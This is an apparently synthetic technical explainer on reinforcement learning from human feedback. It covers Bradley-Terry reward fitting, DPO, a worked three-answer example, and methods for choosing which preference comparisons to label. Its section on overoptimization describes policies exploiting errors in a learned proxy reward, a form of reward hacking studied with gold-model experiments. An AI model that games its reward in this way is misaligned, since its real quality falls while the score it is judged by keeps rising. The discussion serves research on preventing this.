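# Choosing preference queries and estimating rewards conservatively in reinforcement learning from human feedback

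## Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system toward a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to score well. In RLHF, the score comes from a model fitted to people's judgements. These are usually comparisons, in which an annotator looks at two responses, or two short segments of behaviour, and says which is better. The method is best known for training large language models, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) also describes uses in image generation, games, robotics and continuous control.

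People can compare two behaviors more easily than they can write a reward function or demonstrate a task. A hand-written reward often has loopholes, and a system that optimizes it hard tends to find them. Demonstrations need somebody who can do the task well, and a system that learns from them struggles to outperform the demonstrator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found that between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games they studied. Contractors gave this feedback by comparing pairs of one- to two-second video clips, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. The feedback covered less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

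People's time is expensive, so every system that learns a reward from comparisons works from a limited number of labels. Its developers must therefore decide which comparisons to show annotators and how far to trust the learned reward where labels are few or biased.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure for language models in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. The result is the reference policy, a policy being a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Next, they sample pairs of responses from it, ask annotators to choose between them, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they train the policy to score highly on the reward model while keeping it close to the reference policy.

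### From comparisons to a reward model

The link between a choice and a reward is an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

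The log-odds that one response is preferred to another equal its reward minus the other's. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. For clips of behaviour, they add up the rewards along each clip and compare the totals.

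Fitting the reward model is then a matter of maximum likelihood. Given $n$ labelled comparisons, with $y_w$ the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In practice the reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number.

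The formula contains rewards only as differences, and this limits what any amount of data can teach. Add a quantity $f(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$. Then

$$[r(x,y_1)+f(x)]-[r(x,y_2)+f(x)] = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),$$

so every choice probability stays the same, and so does the likelihood of every dataset. Comparisons cannot tell the two reward functions apart. The zero point is a convention. It also follows that a response may win all its comparisons and still be poor, if the competition was worse. For training a policy the ambiguity is harmless, because Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by such an $f(x)$ lead to the same optimal policy under the objective described below.

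Annotators sometimes misread or misclick even when the answer is obvious, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts that mistakes vanish as the gap in reward between two responses grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

### From a reward model to a policy

A policy trained on the fitted reward $\hat r$ alone could wander to responses unlike any that annotators saw. The standard objective charges for distance from the reference policy:

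$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from $\pi$, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as $\pi$ puts more probability on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Developers most often optimize the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. Best-of-$n$ sampling, which takes less computation, draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

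The objective has an exact solution, and a well-known shortcut follows from it. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. The quantity to maximize is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

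Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$ and a KL divergence is never negative, the best choice is $\pi=\pi^*$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is exactly the sort of term that cancels when two rewards are subtracted. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the Bradley-Terry likelihood and obtained a loss that involves only the policy:

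$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)}\Big).$$

This is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward, and DPO fits it by maximum likelihood. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and the same limited labels.

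### Coverage and overoptimization

As a policy trains, both the responses it learns from and the human labels can become outdated. Fully online learning renews both. Christiano and colleagues did this by sending clips of the system's latest behaviour to annotators throughout training, and found that it kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. DPO in its original form is offline, with a fixed set of responses and labels. The usual PPO procedure falls between the two, since it keeps generating new responses but scores them with a reward model trained once on old labels. Some papers call that online too, so the term may refer to new responses alone or to new human labels as well.

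With a fixed set of labels, much depends on whether they concern the sort of response that the trained policy ends up producing. This is the question of coverage. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by a ratio. If $\mu$ is the distribution from which the labelled responses came, then $\mu$ covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ when

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\le C.$$

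If a response makes up half of the policy's output but only one in a thousand of the labelled responses, the ratio is 500, and the reward model's error on that response counts 500 times as heavily as it did in training. Global coverage requires a bound on this ratio for every possible policy, while local coverage requires one only for policies within some KL distance of the reference, which is much easier to satisfy. However, a small KL divergence does not by itself guarantee a small ratio. Song and colleagues calculate that at a divergence of $\varepsilon$ the ratio can be as large as $\exp(\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x))$. For a response with probability 0.1 and a divergence of 1, the ratio can reach about 22,000.

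Poor coverage is one of the main routes to overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers had often seen the effect before anyone measured it with care, because measuring it takes a great many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the cost by letting a large reward model stand in for the human. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The authors trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked what the gold model made of the results. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted it:

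$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\beta$ is a fitted coefficient, unrelated to the $\beta$ that weights divergence above. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Its form, chosen from data with $n$ up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results of runs with $n$ up to 60,000.

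They suggest two mechanisms. First, selecting for a high score partly selects for errors that inflate the score. This makes the true gain smaller than the predicted one, but would never make it negative if the errors are well-behaved. Second, some responses fall outside the proxy's training distribution, which they think is the main cause of the actual decline. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

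More data reduced the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, though, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same labels four times instead of once made no difference. The KL penalty did not help in their set-up either. It made training stop sooner along the same curve, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. The experiment also leaves out the error that arises when people's labels don't match what they want, because a gold model's labels match its own scores by construction.

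DPO is also prone to overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the reinforcement learning curve also fitted the quality of policies trained by DPO and similar methods, as judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

How the number of labels enters was less clear until recently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit from a stylized model in which true rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain over the reference policy is at most about

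$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log M\}},$$

leaving aside a constant for how many responses are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning about $M$ is short. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, a policy has no information about any others, and the largest of $N$ normal draws exceeds the mean by roughly $s\sqrt{2\log N}$. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Anything beyond that risks optimizing against error.

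Their experiments, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, fit the prediction closely. They firmly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ less clearly, and $\log M$ fits marginally better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Either way, the returns diminish steeply. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The theory assumes, however, that the pairs were chosen in advance without any knowledge of the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when earlier answers guide the choice of later questions.

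### An example with three answers

Suppose a system must make both decisions about three candidate answers to one prompt: a baseline C and two alternatives, A and B. Annotators compared A with C 100 times and preferred A 73 times. They compared B with C only 4 times and preferred B 3 times. Nobody has compared A with B.

Since only differences matter, set the reward of C to zero. Let $\theta$ be the reward of A, so that $p=\sigma(\theta)$ is the probability that A beats C. The log-likelihood of the 100 labels is

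$$\ell(\theta)=73\log\sigma(\theta)+27\log(1-\sigma(\theta)),\qquad \ell'(\theta)=73-100\,\sigma(\theta).$$

The derivative is zero when $\sigma(\theta)=0.73$, which gives $\hat\theta_A=\log(0.73/0.27)=0.99$. The same steps for B give $\hat\theta_B=\log(0.75/0.25)=1.10$.

The standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood. Its second derivative is $-n\,p(1-p)$, so each comparison contributes $p(1-p)$ to the Fisher information, the measure of how precisely the data pin down $\theta$. For large samples, as Liu and colleagues set out, the estimate is approximately normal around the true value with a variance equal to the inverse of the total information. Hence

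$$\mathrm{SE}_A=\frac{1}{\sqrt{100\times0.73\times0.27}}=0.23,\qquad \mathrm{SE}_B=\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\times0.75\times0.25}}=1.15.$$

| Answer | Wins against C | Estimated reward | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.55 to 1.44 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 1.15 | −1.16 to 3.36 |
| C | (baseline) | 0 | (fixed) | (fixed) |

Four labels are a small sample, so the figure of 1.15 is only a rough guide. B's estimate would have been 0 if one of its wins had been a loss, and infinite if it had won all four. By contrast, changing one label moves A's estimate by about 0.05.

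The case also illustrates two kinds of uncertainty. Annotators disagree about A and C, with 27 in 100 preferring C. This disagreement is label noise, and collecting more labels would not remove it. Ignorance of B's true reward is epistemic uncertainty, which more labels do reduce. The standard error halves each time the number of labels quadruples, and B would need about 105 comparisons to match A's precision. *RewardUQ* (2026) adopts the convention that all the noise is in the annotator's choice, so any remaining uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Neural reward models have no such simple formula for a standard error, and researchers often measure epistemic uncertainty by training several models and comparing their predictions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) does this with an ensemble of value estimates, and uses repeated annotations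 of the same action to estimate noise separately.

A naive learner uses only the estimates and picks B, whose estimate comes from just four labels. The gap between B and A is 0.10, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.23^2+1.15^2}\approx1.18$, so the data hardly favour either. The KL penalty does not correct for this uncertainty. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability, the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ chooses B 45% of the time, A 40% and C 15%. With $\beta=0.1$ it chooses B 74% of the time. B stays ahead of A at every value of $\beta$ because the penalty depends on how often the reference policy gives an answer, not on how many people have judged it.

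Suppose we can pay for one more comparison. Should the annotator compare B with C again, A with B, or even A with C? And if a user needs a reply before another label arrives, should the system give A or B?

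## What makes a comparison informative

To choose which comparisons to label next, a system uses the current reward model to calculate a selection score for each unlabelled pair. Annotators label the pairs with the highest scores, the developers refit the reward model, and the cycle repeats with a new pool of pairs. Researchers call this active learning. Different scores use different definitions of an informative label. For the three answers above, some scores rate a 101st comparison of A with C higher than a fifth comparison of B with C, and others do not.

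### Noisy labels and uncertain rewards

Let $\hat p=\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2)\big)$ be the current model's probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. The simplest score is the predictive entropy,

$$H(\hat p)=-\hat p\log_2\hat p-(1-\hat p)\log_2(1-\hat p),$$

which equals 1 bit when the model expects an even split and falls to 0 as the model becomes sure of the answer. Comparing A with B scores 1.00 bits, A with C scores 0.84, and B with C scores 0.81. Entropy therefore ranks the 101st comparison of A with C above the fifth comparison of B with C, only because a split of 73 to 27 is slightly closer to even than one of 75 to 25. The number of labels behind each estimate does not enter the formula.

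A comparison can have high entropy and still be uninformative. Suppose that annotators have compared two responses 1,000 times and split 500 to 500. The model predicts an even split, so the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit. But another label would raise the Fisher information only from 250 to 250.25 and lower the standard error of the reward difference from 0.06325 to 0.06321, because we already know very precisely how much the annotators disagree. Comparing a response with an exact copy of itself also has an entropy of 1 bit, but we could learn nothing about the reward from any number of labels.

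Ensemble disagreement avoids this mistake by looking at how much several models differ. With $K$ reward models trained separately, and $\hat p_k$ for the prediction of model $k$, the score is the variance

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\hat p_k-\bar p)^2,\qquad \bar p=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k.$$

Christiano and colleagues selected clips in this way. After 1,000 evenly split labels, every model should predict about 50%, so the variance is close to zero. In the example, if the models' estimates varied as widely as the standard errors suggest, their predictions would have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points for A with C, 20 for B with C and 23 for A with B. This score's weakness is that the estimates in real ensembles may not vary like that. Models with the same architecture and data can all make the same wrong prediction about a pair, and that pair then scores zero.

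Expected information gain starts from a posterior distribution over the reward, meaning the probability of each possible reward function given the labels so far. The score is the amount by which the next label should reduce uncertainty about the reward. Because mutual information is symmetric, it can also be written as uncertainty about the label:

$$\mathrm{IG}=H\big(\mathbb E[p]\big)-\mathbb E\big[H(p)\big].$$

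Here the expectation is over the posterior. The first term is the predictive entropy. The second is the entropy that would remain if we knew the true reward, so subtracting it removes the annotators' disagreement and leaves the epistemic part. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), a method from 2011, uses this score.

The subtraction makes a large difference in the hard case. With a uniform prior on $p$, the predictive entropy is 1 bit both for a pair whose labels have split 500 to 500 and for a pair that nobody has labelled. The expected gain from one more answer is 0.0007 bits for the first pair and 0.28 bits for the second, nearly 400 times as much.

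When the posterior is narrow, the formula simplifies. Expanding $H$ around the mean prediction $\bar p$ gives, in natural units,

$$\mathrm{IG}\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

This is the ensemble's variance divided by twice the label noise. The two scores therefore usually rank pairs similarly, but information gain gives more weight to disagreement about pairs where one option is strongly favored, because a surprising answer there would be more informative.

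Posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, does not score pairs at all. The system draws a complete reward function at random from the posterior and finds the response that would be best if it were true. To turn this into a rule for comparisons, it makes two independent draws,

$$\theta^{(1)},\theta^{(2)}\sim P(\theta\mid\text{labels}),\qquad y_j=\arg\max_y r_{\theta^{(j)}}(x,y),$$

and asks the annotator to compare $y_1$ with $y_2$, drawing again if they are the same. With normal approximations for the three answers, B comes out best in 54% of draws, A in 46%, and C almost never. The annotator would practically always see A and B. A response that is certainly poor never appears, however little anyone knows about exactly how poor it is.

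### Fisher information and D-optimal design

The other main family of scores comes from the classical statistics of experimental design. Let the reward be a weighted sum of features, $r(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top\beta$, and let $z_i=\phi(x_i,y_{i,1})-\phi(x_i,y_{i,2})$ be the difference in features within pair $i$. The Fisher information about the weights is then the matrix

$$\mathcal I=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^\top,$$

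and its inverse is approximately the covariance matrix of the estimated weights. As Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out, a comparison contributes a lot when its two responses have very different features and when its outcome is hard to predict. They compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about the strength of either.

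These two conditions pull against each other, because responses with very different features usually have different rewards too. Suppose there is a single feature and we can choose how far apart the two responses lie. With a reward gap of $u$, the contribution is proportional to $u^2\sigma'(u)$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac2u=\tanh\frac u2,$$

whose solution is $u\approx2.4$. At that gap the better response wins 92% of the time. The most informative comparison in this setting is far from a coin flip, whereas entropy would select a pair of identical responses.

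With several weights, the information is a matrix, and developers need a single number to optimize. D-optimal design maximizes the matrix's determinant. The volume of the confidence region for the weights is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det\mathcal I}$, so maximizing the determinant minimizes that volume. A-optimal design minimizes the sum of the variances of the weights, and G-optimal design minimizes the largest variance among a set of predictions. Shen and colleagues choose the determinant because it does not require inverting the matrix or specifying in advance which predictions matter.

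In the example with three answers, the weights are simply the rewards of A and B, with C fixed at zero. The existing labels give

$$\mathcal I=\begin{pmatrix}19.71&0\\0&0.75\end{pmatrix},\qquad\det\mathcal I=14.78.$$

Another comparison of A with C adds $0.73\times0.27=0.197$ to the first entry and raises the determinant by 1%. Another comparison of B with C adds $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$ to the second entry, which raises it by 25%. Comparing A with B changes all four entries, and here the matrix determinant lemma helps:

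$$\det(M+w\,zz^\top)=\det M\,\big(1+w\,z^\top M^{-1}z\big).$$

To see why this holds, take $M$ out as a factor, which leaves $\det(I+w\,M^{-1}zz^\top)$. That matrix stretches the direction $M^{-1}z$ by $1+w\,z^\top M^{-1}z$ and leaves every direction at right angles to $z$ unchanged. For A against B, $z=(1,-1)^\top$ and the predicted split is 47 to 53, so $w=0.249$ and

$$w\,z^\top M^{-1}z=0.249\times\Big(\frac1{19.71}+\frac1{0.75}\Big)=0.249\times1.384=0.345.$$

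The determinant rises by 34.5%. The variance of the estimated reward difference between A and B is 1.384, the square of the standard error of 1.18 found earlier. So this proportional increase from one label equals the label's noise variance multiplied by the variance of the estimated reward difference for that pair.

This also connects D-optimal design to expected information gain. The entropy of a normal distribution is half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, plus a constant, so if the posterior is approximately normal, one label provides about $\tfrac12\log(1+w\,z^\top M^{-1}z)$ nats of information. For the pair split 500 to 500, this is $\tfrac12\log(1+0.25\times0.004)=0.0005$ nats, or 0.0007 bits, which agrees with the earlier figure.

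| Next comparison | Predictive entropy | Spread of ensemble predictions | Rise in determinant | Standard error of A minus B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 0.84 bits | 4 points | 1% | 1.18 |
| B with C | 0.81 bits | 20 points | 25% | 1.06 |
| A with B | 1.00 bits | 23 points | 34.5% | 1.01 |

All of these scores rank A against B first, and only entropy ranks A against C second. A is a better opponent for B than C is, mostly because the match is more even. A's reward is known almost as well as C's, and a 47 to 53 match has a third more label variance than a 75 to 25 match. However, the calculation uses current estimates in place of the true probabilities, and the estimate for B rests on four labels.

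### Selecting with a reward model's last layer

A neural reward model has no fixed list of features, so Shen and colleagues take the features from the model itself. They write the reward as

$$r(x,y)=F_\theta(x,y)^\top\beta,$$

where $F_\theta$ stands for all the layers except the last and $\beta$ for the weights of the last, linear layer. For each candidate pair they compute the difference in $F_\theta$, predict the split with the current model, and look for the batch whose comparisons together have the largest determinant. After annotators label the batch, they retrain all the layers, so the features themselves change before the next round. One version scores the new batch alone. The other, which they call past-aware, adds the information from the labels already collected, as in the example above.

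The search over batches needs a shortcut, since nobody can try every way to choose a few hundred pairs from 20,000. Shen and colleagues give each candidate a weight of 1 if it is in the batch and 0 if not, treat the weights as continuous, and approximate the score by its gradient at the point where all weights are 1. They then take the pairs with the largest gradients. For the logarithm of the determinant, that gradient works out to

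$$\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,z_i^\top M^{-1}z_i,$$

with $M$ now the information in the whole pool. It is the same quantity as in the determinant lemma, and a pair scores highly when few others in the pool resemble it.

They tested eight scores on two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In each round they drew 500 prompts and used each score to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. They then measured how well the resulting reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was. Both versions of D-optimal design did better than the other scores with the same number of labels, and their results varied less between runs. The other scores included entropy, BatchBALD (a version of BALD for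 whole batches), and a score that pairs the responses with the most different estimated rewards.

A two-dimensional toy problem in the same paper suggests why. Entropy-based selection chose pairs with nearly equal reward, along the contours of the reward function. The score based on large reward differences repeatedly compared extreme points with many others. D-optimal design spread its comparisons over the space and often compared several points with the same reference point, which places them all on a common scale.

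"Gold" reward models supplied the labels, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, so none of the pairs were hard to judge in the way that some are for people. The method also counts only the uncertainty in the last layer. If the features don't capture a quality that people care about, two responses that differ only in that quality have almost the same features, and the pair scores close to zero even though the model has learned nothing about that quality. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the approach depends on informative features, and they suspect that it works because the embeddings of large language models are already close to linear in the reward.

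Shen and colleagues' more surprising finding is that allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts, as well as to the same prompt, in most cases improved efficiency for every score, and for entropy most of all. Allowing these pairs turns 500 prompts into millions of possible comparisons.

Some of the information in such comparisons only determines the prompt-wide term $f(x)$ described earlier, which does not help a policy. But the tests measured rankings within each prompt, so the improvement must have another source. One likely source is that responses to different prompts differ in more ways, and the last layer uses the same weights for all of them. It is uncertain whether people could supply these labels. A gold model scores every response on one scale, so it can rank a recipe against an apology, but a person may have no settled opinion about which is better.

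### The argument for near-ties

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about all the weights together, even when that uncertainty affects no decision. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, object that this ignores what is specific to preference learning. Their task is to predict which response people prefer in every pair in a pool, which requires only the sign of each reward difference. Whether we know the sign depends on whether the confidence interval for the difference includes zero, not on how wide the interval is. D-optimal and G-optimal designs account for how wide the intervals are but not where they lie.

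Their objective follows from asking how many labels it takes to get a sign right. Let $z^\top\theta^*$ be the true reward difference for a pair, which they call its margin. The prediction is correct once the estimation error is smaller than the margin. If the labels are divided among the pairs in proportions $\lambda$, then after $t$ labels the error is at most about

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt t}\,\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z},\qquad H(\lambda)=\sum_{z'}\lambda_{z'}\,p_{z'}(1-p_{z'})\,z'z'^\top,$$

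where $c$ grows slowly with $t$ and with the confidence required. Requiring this to be less than $|z^\top\theta^*|$ and solving for $t$ shows that the pair needs a number of labels proportional to $z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z/(z^\top\theta^*)^2$. The best division of labels makes the worst such ratio as small as possible:

$$\rho^*=\min_\lambda\max_z\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

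G-optimal design has the same form without the denominator, apart from how it weights label noise. The denominator shifts labels toward near-ties, because the number of labels needed to settle a pair grows with the inverse square of its margin.

The margins are not known in advance, so the algorithm works in rounds, beginning with a warm-up based on G-optimal design. In each later round, it recomputes how to divide the labels for the pairs whose sign is still in doubt, collects labels, removes every pair whose estimated margin exceeds a threshold, and then halves the threshold. When no pairs are left, it collects new labels for all the comparisons it chose, because its confidence bound holds only if the choice of comparisons does not depend on earlier answers.

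Zhao and Jun prove that, with any chosen probability, the final model predicts every pair correctly. The method needs at most $\rho^*$ labels times logarithmic factors, plus terms for the warm-up and for keeping the estimates stable. They also prove that if the true log-odds of every pair stay within a bound $B$, any method with the same guarantee needs a number of labels at least proportional to $8\kappa_B\rho^*$. Here $\kappa_B$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ that the bound allows. The factor $8\kappa_B$ is about 1.6 for $B=1$ and 0.36 for $B=3$, so "nearly optimal" is fair only when preferences are not too lopsided.

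The further terms are substantial in practice. For 100 pairs with 15 features and 95% confidence, the formula gives about five million labels for the warm-up alone. Zhao and Jun tested a practical version of the algorithm on synthetic data of that size, using 75 warm-up labels. The proof does not apply to this version, but it still settled more pairs than each of five alternatives at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the pair with the smallest estimated margin and so gives the same ranking as entropy, did much worse. The near-ties all differed in one shared direction, so uncertainty sampling left the other directions almost unexplored.

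For everyday use they propose a greedy rule, which selects the pair with the largest

$$D(z)-|z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where $D(z)$ is half the width of the confidence interval. This is how far the interval must shrink before it excludes zero. With the 95% intervals from the example, the score is 2.20 for A against B, 1.16 for B against C and −0.55 for A against C, whose sign the labels have settled.

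If $d$ unrelated pairs all have a margin of 1 except for one with a small margin $\varepsilon$, a rule based on width alone divides its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ of them. The greedy rule stops querying each easy pair once its sign is clear, so it needs on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 200 labels instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

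On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, which has human labels, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives, averaged over 50 runs. D-optimal design did well early on and then improved little. Zhao and Jun say this is because their D-optimal baseline ignores the labels it collects, but the formula they give for it includes the current estimates. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. On another dataset, Nectar, it matched the greedy rule at larger budgets.

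The experiments also used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule did best under both larger models at all three label budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was among its smaller leads, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. These experiments trained only a linear layer on fixed embeddings.

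The goal itself is open to question, because near-ties take the most labels to settle and a policy loses the least reward by getting them wrong. Considered on its own, a pair with a true split of 73 to 27 takes about 20 labels to settle at 95% confidence. A pair with a split of 51 to 49 takes about 9,600, and a policy that picks the wrong response loses only 0.04 in reward. As the labels for a pair approach a 500 to 500 split, the greedy rule keeps returning to that pair even though there is almost nothing left to learn about it.

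Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should do more than identify a winner. A model that can pick out the best of three responses may still be unable to rank the other two, and training uses that ranking as well. This is a good reason to care about pairs other than the top one, but a weaker reason to care about tiny differences. Zhao and Jun do not settle how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

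### Why a batch needs variety

Collecting one comparison at a time is rarely practical because annotators work in parallel and would have to wait for retraining after every label. Systems therefore select tens or hundreds of comparisons at once, and the pairs with the highest individual scores may all provide the same information.

Suppose a fourth answer, D, has the same record as B, with 3 wins in 4 comparisons with C. A single comparison of A with D then raises the determinant by 34.5%, just as a single comparison of A with B does. In a batch of ten, comparing A with B every time multiplies the determinant by $1+10\times0.345=4.5$, while comparing A with B five times and A with D five times multiplies it by about $(1+5\times0.345)^2=7.4$. Repeating a comparison has diminishing returns because each repetition leaves less uncertainty for the next to reduce.

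Entropy doesn't account for overlap between queries, since a batch's score is the sum of its members' scores and a duplicate counts in full. D-optimal design penalizes overlap without an extra rule, because the determinant of a sum of matrices is not the sum of their determinants. BatchBALD does too, by calculating the information gain from all the labels in a batch jointly. The gradient shortcut of Shen and colleagues loses some of this benefit. It gives low scores to pairs that have many near-copies in the pool, but two identical pairs still get identical scores, and both may end up in the batch. Their D-optimal methods worked better with small batches and frequent retraining, which limits the damage from such overlap and keeps the predictions current. The other scores showed no clear trend with batch size.

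It is even possible to choose every comparison before collecting a single label. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for sequences of behaviour. Their algorithm first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then repeatedly finds the two policies whose expected features differ most in directions not yet covered,

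$$\max_{\pi,\pi'}\ (\phi_\pi-\phi_{\pi'})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi_\pi-\phi_{\pi'}),$$

and adds the outer product of that difference to $\Sigma$ before choosing the next two. By the determinant lemma, each step picks the pair that increases $\det\Sigma$ the most. The update needs no label, so the system can work out the entire list in advance and people can answer it in parallel.

The drawback is that without labels, there is no way to predict which comparisons will be lopsided, so the factor $p(1-p)$ drops out. In Zhan and colleagues' guarantee, the number of comparisons needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy grows with $\kappa^2d^2/\epsilon^2$, among other factors, where $d$ is the number of features at each time step and $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$. At a reward gap of 3, $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$ is already about 22.

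### Information about the reward and about the best policy

The purpose of a reward model is to produce a good policy, and some facts about the reward don't affect what that policy should do. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) gave this idea a general form in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, and it has shaped the field since. Their example is a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes are unknown. The robot can take four steps, and only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's taste for cherries or pears can't affect the choice between them. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, while a method that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods.

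Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against aiming directly for information about which policy is optimal. First, tracking a probability for every possible policy is not feasible. Second, if several policies are about equally good, finding the best one isn't worth many labels. The second reason is also the strongest reason to doubt the value of settling near-ties.

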